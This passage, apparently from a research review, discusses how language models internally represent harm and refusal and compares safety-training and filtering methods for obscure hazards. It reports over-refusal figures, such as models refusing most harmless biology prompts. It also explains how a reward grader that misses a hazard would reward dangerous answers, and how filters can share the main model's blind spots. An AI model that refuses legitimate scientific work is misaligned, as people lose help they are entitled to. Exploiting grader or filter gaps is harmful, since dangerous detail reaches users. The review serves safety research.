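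This experiment probably left out obscure harms. Its 11 categories are well known, and Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This filter makes the directions cleaner, but it excludes every harmful request that the model failed to refuse, so the general direction may represent only the kinds of harm that the model already refuses.

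### Whether refusal uses the harm signal

A model could recognise harm and still base its refusals on something else. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that chat software adds, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

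Steering along the harm direction made models describe harmless requests as harmful and refuse them. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing whether they judged a request harmful. According to the researchers' summary, harm directions varied between categories, while refusal directions were more consistent.

The judgement test has a weakness. The models had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, but the refusal direction might simply make negative words such as "No" more likely. The judgement would then appear unchanged whatever the model had concluded. When a reader of the summary doubted that answering "No" counts as a real refusal, the researchers replied that the direction mostly encodes words that express refusal, whose meaning depends on the context, which is compatible with this explanation. The steering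 result for harm doesn't have this problem, because it changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly".

*HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were very similar in the middle layers and most different in the late ones. A study that examined only one layer could therefore find them closely aligned or clearly separate, depending on the layer.

Park and colleagues found that recognition and refusal can be loosely connected. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal specific to hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The signal for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. The order of the categories also varied more between models for refusal than for judgements of harm. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases,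 so they may have missed some worded differently.

Li and colleagues found a similar distinction in single responses. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic description of domestic violence, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. The model refused, so both were right. Among harmful requests alone, the probe for unsafe responses distinguished those that would get safe answers from those that would get unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.973. So before Llama writes anything, its activations contain information about how it will respond, not just whether the request is harmful.

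In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tested what Olmo 3's decision to refuse depends on by swapping parts of its activations between the two requests in each of 42 closely matched pairs. If a decision depends on the swapped part, the swap should move the decision on one request towards the decision on the other. Swapping more of the model's representation of moral content changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what swapping a single harm direction produced. Olmo 3's refusals therefore seem to use a narrow signal of harm and little of the model's wider moral knowledge.

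About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. That portion could include words, topics or sentence form, but the experiment doesn't identify which. The result may also be specific to Olmo 3, because the same kind of swap in Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals depend on moral content more broadly.

Different kinds of refusal may have little in common except that the model declines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests too vague to answer, and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct. Steering along any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected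 how the model phrased its refusals.

These results suggest that many separate harm detectors may trigger one shared refusal mechanism. A refusal alone doesn't show which detector triggered it or how many kinds of harm the detectors cover. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found some of the connections between detectors and refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off internal features tied to one category of refusal selectively reduced refusals in that category.

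### How the findings bear on the four hypotheses

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Finding | What it measures | Bearing on what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning for one harm reduces others (Orgad and colleagues) | Production of harmful text | Fits a general concept, but also a topic list that leads to shared parameters |
| Probes fail on new datasets (Wang and colleagues) | What a probe learned from its examples | Fits all four hypotheses |
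| Models label harmful prompts correctly when asked (Wang and colleagues) | Recognition of mostly famous harms | Counts against a word list as the whole of the model's knowledge, though not as the basis of its refusals |
| Some categories have extra harm signals (Park and colleagues) | Recognition of harm, by category | Fits a mixture of a general concept and a topic list |
| Refusal follows a narrow harm signal in Olmo 3 (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*) | What the decision to refuse uses | Favours a general concept, but leaves room for words and topics |
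| Different refusal directions have similar effects (Joad and colleagues) | The act of refusing | Fits all four hypotheses |

Models seem most likely to have a general signal of harm that influences refusal, along with signals for particular categories and a sensitivity to certain words. A word list alone doesn't easily explain the steering results or Kwon's finding that models refuse many harmful requests that contain no listed trigger words. It is much harder to tell from the evidence whether models have a general concept of harm or a long list of harmful topics, because every harm tested is probably on that list.

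None of these studies tests the remaining hypothesis, that a model has a sound concept of harm but doesn't recognise some hazards. This may be the most important possibility for obscure specialist hazards, because a harm signal can only respond to a danger that the model has inferred from the prompt.

An evaluator with an open model could test for a general concept of harm by training a probe on pairs of famous harmful and harmless requests that share their vocabulary, then applying it to obscure hazards and equally obscure harmless subjects. If the probe scored the hazards high and the model still helped, the model would be recognising the danger without acting on it. If the hazards scored no higher than the harmless subjects, the model might not have recognised the danger, or the probe might not have carried over to obscure subjects. To tell which, the evaluator could state the danger in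 the prompt, and could also ask the model directly whether the request could cause harm. The evaluator should run the same test on a classifier that uses only the words and, if the developer has published an untrained copy of the model, on a probe trained on that copy. If either did as well as the main probe, the scores would not be evidence that the model recognises harm.

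## Choosing training data and methods that reach obscure harms

Adding obscure hazards to the safety training data should stop a model from helping with those hazards, but nobody can list every obscure hazard, and training on more refusals tends to make a model refuse harmless questions too. Developers therefore look for more informative examples, train models to give reasons or apply written rules, reward safe answers instead of refusals, or put a separate filter around the model. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on standard benchmarks of well-known harms, so the case for using them on obscure ones rests more on how the methods work than on direct tests.

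### Choosing examples that cover more harms

*STAR-1* built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models from 529,816 harmful instructions, which came from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a reasoned response to each, and GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. *STAR-1* then cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example from the most over-represented combination of source and harm category.

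They trained five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the resulting dataset, STAR-1. The average share of safe answers on four standard benchmarks rose from 54% to 94%, while average accuracy on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge fell by 1.1 percentage points. On the two smallest models, training on STAR-1 produced 92% safe answers, compared with 71% for SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 examples. Training on a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain produced 67%, so using the full set added only about 4 points.

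The scoring step may disproportionately remove examples about obscure hazards. If DeepSeek-R1 didn't recognise a hazard, its response was probably unsafe or badly reasoned, and a competent judge would have rejected the example. The balancing step can't correct this, because it balances categories and sources but doesn't account for how well known each harm is. Comparing page views for the hazards in the 6% of examples that passed and the 94% that failed would show whether this happened.

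Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, chose examples by their effect inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into a very large number of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject, such as biological weapons. If a feature is active in a share p of prompts, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and

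score = log-odds in safety data − log-odds in ordinary instructions.

Li and colleagues treated every feature with a positive score as safety-related. They then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety-related features per word. Without the division by length, this method would favor long prompts just because they mention more things.

The method scores features by log-odds so that rare ones can score highly. A feature active in 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones scores 4.6, while one active in 60% and 50% scores 0.4. But the method uses only the sign of the score, except to break ties, and subtracting one percentage from the other would give the same sign, so log-odds adds little for obscure harms. Counting every feature once, however common it is, does help with rare harms.

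To test the selection method, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful prompts from one dataset in each of five ways. They trained the same model, which had no earlier safety training, on each set. The table shows the model's rate of unsafe answers for each set, averaged over the two benchmarks that contain both plain and disguised requests.

| How the prompts were chosen | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, disguised requests |
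|---|---|---|
| Most new features per word | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| Most new features | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Groups of similar text | 5.1% | 21.1% |
| At random | 5.8% | 22.0% |
| Fewest features | 4.5% | 24.1% |

Covering more features clearly helped with disguised requests. With plain requests, the training set chosen to cover as few features as possible did almost as well as the best set and better than a random one. An honest question about an obscure hazard is a plain request, so these results only weakly support using the method on obscure hazards. Coverage might matter more for obscure hazards than on general benchmarks, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

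The full LIS dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones that sound harmful. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on it gave 4.4% unsafe answers and 27.7% over-refusal, averaged over several benchmarks. WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, led to 10.8% and 28.5%. TRIDENT-Edge, a set of 19,000 harmful examples, lowered unsafe answers to 2.0%, but the model then refused 49.2% of the harmless prompts. LIS therefore gave the best balance between safety and over-refusal, though not the safest model. It needed about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with an estimated 289 hours for WildJailbreak.

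The method can only choose from the prompts it has, using features that the sparse autoencoder has learned, so the selected data will leave out any hazard missing from the prompts or the features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small dataset may not cover some extreme scenarios.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, also chose examples by their spread in a model's activations. With 50 to 100 adversarial examples, choosing them this way led to slightly more refusals than choosing them at random. The tests again used disguised requests.

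### How much data is enough, and which examples go missing

Li and colleagues argue that a few thousand examples can be enough because pretraining has already taught a model to recognize harmful content, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse. They also cite earlier research in which training on more than about 2,000 safety examples increased over-refusal.

If that is right, small datasets should work worst for hazards that pretraining barely covered. A small dataset is also unlikely to include any particular rare hazard. Suppose four of STAR-1's 40,961 candidate prompts concern the same obscure hazard. If the makers had chosen 1,000 at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would be

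1 − (1 − 1,000/40,961)⁴ ≈ 9%.

A model trained on the 1,000 would almost always have to extend its refusals to that hazard from other examples.

Harmful prompts can also drop out of the training data because the model fails to refuse them. In *Safety for Whom?*, a study of refusals about political persuasion, the model writes its own training examples. The researchers put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, and a filter checks whether the response is a refusal. One attempt per prompt left 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%, without a usable refusal. Researchers usually discard such prompts, although these may be the hardest ones. Retrying with firmer instructions reduced the number to 79, or 0.20%. Another repair, which takes less compute, is to attach a general-purpose refusal to each failed prompt. The researchers don't claim that either repair leads to a better final model.

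All these prompts concern one topic, so they don't show whether prompts about obscure hazards fail more often than prompts about famous ones. A developer should at least read a sample of the failures before discarding them. A category may look well covered when the prompts are written but lose a fifth of them when the failures are discarded, perhaps those about the least familiar hazards.

### Adding harmless requests for contrast

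The same study shows that a safety score can mislead when harmless prompts aren't tested too. After training on refusals about political persuasion, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2%, so much of the improvement may come from general caution rather than transfer from one narrow topic.

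To counter this, the researchers wrote harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. They tested the effect on new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request about the same thing. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to one version of the training data cut refusals of harmless test requests from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of harmful test requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The gap between the two rates grew from 59 to 84 percentage points, so the model had become better at telling the requests apart as well as less cautious.

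The source of the harmless answers mattered as well. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside dataset with filtered answers the model had written itself, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The two sets of prompts were nearly identical, but only the second set of answers had been filtered, so either the filtering or the change of author could explain the drop.

Xue and colleagues trained two copies of their Llama 3 model, using different harmless examples to contrast with their harmful prompts. For one copy they used about 22,000 ordinary instructions. For the other they used 248 matched examples, which were the harmless parts left over from those prompts.

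| Test | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals, school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack success rate, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples limited over-refusal far more than the much larger ordinary set did, but they also led to more harmful answers. The model still refused over half of the hardest harmless prompts. *STAR-1* reports a similar tradeoff from adding up to 915 harmless variants of its own prompts. In two models, the share of XSTest questions that did not trigger over-refusal rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe answers on the safety benchmarks fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

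All these contrast examples share subjects with the harmful prompts in the training data, and the tests used political prompts or general benchmarks. To use the method for obscure hazards, a developer would need pairs of dangerous and harmless requests from the same specialist subject. A model trained on only the dangerous requests may learn to refuse the whole subject, or may learn that the subject is always safe if it is trained on only the harmless ones. Writing these pairs requires people who know the subject well enough to tell at what point a request becomes dangerous.

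### Giving reasons instead of stock refusals

A developer can also change the responses without changing the prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* splits each training response into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reasons for refusing. The researchers trained base models on 256 harmful queries mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions, answering the harmful queries with the stock statement, the reasons, or both.

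Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions with both parts, compared with 71% with reasons alone. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests in both cases, but on a second harmful set, compliance rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with reasons alone. Reasons that named the requested act worked better than general ones about "such a request", raising the share of harmless questions answered from 66% to 80%.

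Starting every response with the same opening causes part of the problem, whatever the opening contains. When the researchers began every reasoned response with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal statement, it answered 55%, still well below 71%.

In the study's test for trigger words, adding the stock statement only to training responses about "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" questions from 88% to 72%, while compliance with other questions mostly held up. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. So only 6 points of the 24-point drop seem specific to "money".

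Request-specific reasons could help with obscure hazards because they connect the refusal to what makes the act dangerous, and an unfamiliar hazard may be dangerous in the same way as a familiar one. This is untested because the researchers used only standard benchmarks. The method also requires a person or model that can explain why the request is dangerous.

### Reasoning from a written policy

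Some developers train models to reason before answering. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests, with a short reflection before each refusal. For Llama-2-70B, reflections written by GPT-4 raised compliance with XSTest's harmless questions from 64% to 96%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0% on one test and 1% on another. When models were trained on their own reflections, compliance with harmful requests sometimes rose slightly. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 4% to 7% on one test.

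Policy-based training adds written rules, and OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developer puts the safety policy before a prompt, and a model reasons from the policy and answers. A judge removes unsafe answers. The training example contains the prompt, the reasoning and the answer but not the policy, so the trained model has to recall the rules. *STAR-1* uses a similar method with public data and a separate policy for each of eight harm categories.

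The reasoning in the training examples seems to matter most for small reasoning models. *STAR-1* reports that deleting it lowered the share of safe answers by 36 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 14 points in one with 7 billion and 5 points in one with 8 billion. Ordinary chat models gained slightly more from examples with answers only (14.3 points) than from examples with reasoning (10.7 points).

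Training a model on general rules is attractive for obscure hazards. A rule against helping people make weapons covers every weapon, including ones that no training example mentions. But the model has to notice that the rule applies. OpenAI trained o3 by this method, yet o3 refused one technical request only when the wording sounded malicious. In its published reasoning, o3 treated the neutral version as a calculation and considered the policy only for the malicious-sounding one. This is one example, but it shows how a model can know a rule and not apply it.

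*STAR-1* reports large gains on requests it calls out-of-distribution. The share of safe answers rose by 21 points on WildChat, a set of real conversations, and by 35 points on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests. These prompts are longer and more varied than the usual ones, but nothing suggests their hazards are less well known, so they test new forms of request more than new harms.

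Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, come closer to testing unfamiliar rules. They trained filters to label content as harmful or not, some with written reasoning and some without, then gave them policies that weren't in the training data. One group of policies can contradict the rules the filters learned, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. Reasoning raised the F1 score on this group from 0.818 to 0.882. On a second group, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.871 and 0.876. Reasoning apparently helps a filter follow a rule that conflicts with those it learned in training. But the test supplies the new rule in writing, whereas a model facing an obscure hazard has to connect an unfamiliar fact to a rule it already has.

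### Why broader refusals can block legitimate science

A developer who can't make a model recognise the dangerous requests in a specialist field could make it refuse more requests about that field in general. This would mainly hinder people who work in the field. Someone who treats poisonings or develops vaccines has to ask about the same substances and organisms as someone who wants to misuse them, often in the same words. The more obscure the hazard, the more likely a person asking about it has a professional reason.

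Suppose a model receives 100,000 questions about such a field, 100 of them dangerous, and the developer raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points for all of them. The model then refuses 25 more dangerous requests and 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That might be acceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but for most laboratory hazards it would make the model useless to the people best placed to handle them safely.

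Some models already behave like this. In DeLeeuw's small test, two models refused over 80% of plainly harmless biology prompts. Yuan and colleagues observe that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, meaning the same request could serve research or harm. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has no good response to these questions.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives the model a third option: it can answer in general terms and leave out the details that would help someone do harm. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, with examples of all three kinds of response. In the second stage, the model answers a prompt, and two graders score the answer from 0 to 1. One score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, with larger deductions for more serious violations. The other, h,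 measures helpfulness and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct help. The reward is

r = h × s.

With invented scores, four responses to a dual-use question might compare like this:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full dangerous detail, grader recognises the hazard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
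| Full dangerous detail, grader misses the hazard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method no longer depends on guessing the user's intent. This should help with obscure hazards, because a plainly worded request often gives no sign of intent. An answer also gives the grader more evidence than a question does, such as quantities and steps. But if the grader doesn't recognise the hazard, the dangerous answer earns the highest reward, and training makes such answers more likely.

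Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four answers to each. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit activity, a category that includes biological and cyber risks and most of the dual-use cases. The rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private information. The prompts reflect what users ask, so they probably include few questions about any one obscure hazard.

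The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, except that it failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Those failures were probably less severe, because its unsafe answers generally contained less harmful material. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On malicious prompts, where it explained risks or suggested alternatives instead of flatly refusing, they scored over a point higher on a four-point scale.

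GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in more than their safety training. Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. On 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. OpenAI recruited these reviewers for their record in office work, not for scientific expertise, so they may have rated some dangerous technical answers safe.

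The closest evidence on specialist hazards comes from a test using 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training was about as safe as refusal training on these prompts, and its safe answers were about half a point more helpful. It therefore reduced useless refusals in this field but didn't improve protection. GPT-5 was, however, safer than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Biological weapons are a famous danger even when the details are obscure, and the results don't separate well-known agents from little-known ones.

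### Filters on requests and answers

A filter can check the user's request, the answer, or both. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model. A filter on answers can also catch a hazard that wasn't apparent from the request.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested filters based on Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the filters' training examples after seeing each example's label, so the filters learned to explain existing judgements. If the label for an obscure hazard is wrong, the filter learns a persuasive justification for the wrong label.

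| Filter | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, new policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, all the data | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning, all the data | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |

When trained on only 500 examples, repeated many times, the reasoning filter came within 3% of its full-data performance. On the standard benchmarks, it roughly matched a filter trained on all the data without reasoning. This would be useful for specialist hazards, where a developer might be able to afford 500 expert-labelled examples but not 50,000. However, the 500 examples were a random sample of ordinary safety data, and the benchmarks were also general.

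Reasoning also delays every answer. Sreedhar and colleagues shortened it from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, with no loss on the standard benchmarks. On the new policies, however, the shorter version lost most of the benefit of reasoning. A developer who tuned the filter only on familiar harms would see the time saved but miss this loss.

How much a filter adds depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the main model. Suppose the model refuses 60% of obscure dangerous requests and the filter would catch half of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20% of the requests get through. If the filter catches only requests that the model already refuses, 40% get through, the same as with no filter. This is a real possibility when both learned from similar text. In Shao and colleagues' chemistry study, Llama Guard blocked requests about harmless compounds more often than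 requests about risky ones, which is some evidence of the problem.

A filter can also look up a substance in an official list or database instead of relying on what it learned in training, and the developer can add a new hazard as soon as specialists identify it. Shao and colleagues' program for checking compounds against official lists recognised most substances that authorities later banned, though it did worse on new structures. Looking things up also improved the judge's performance in *SciHazard*. Neither test measured a working filter on obscure requests, but lookup directly addresses the failure to recognise a hazard, whereas adding more refusal examples may not.
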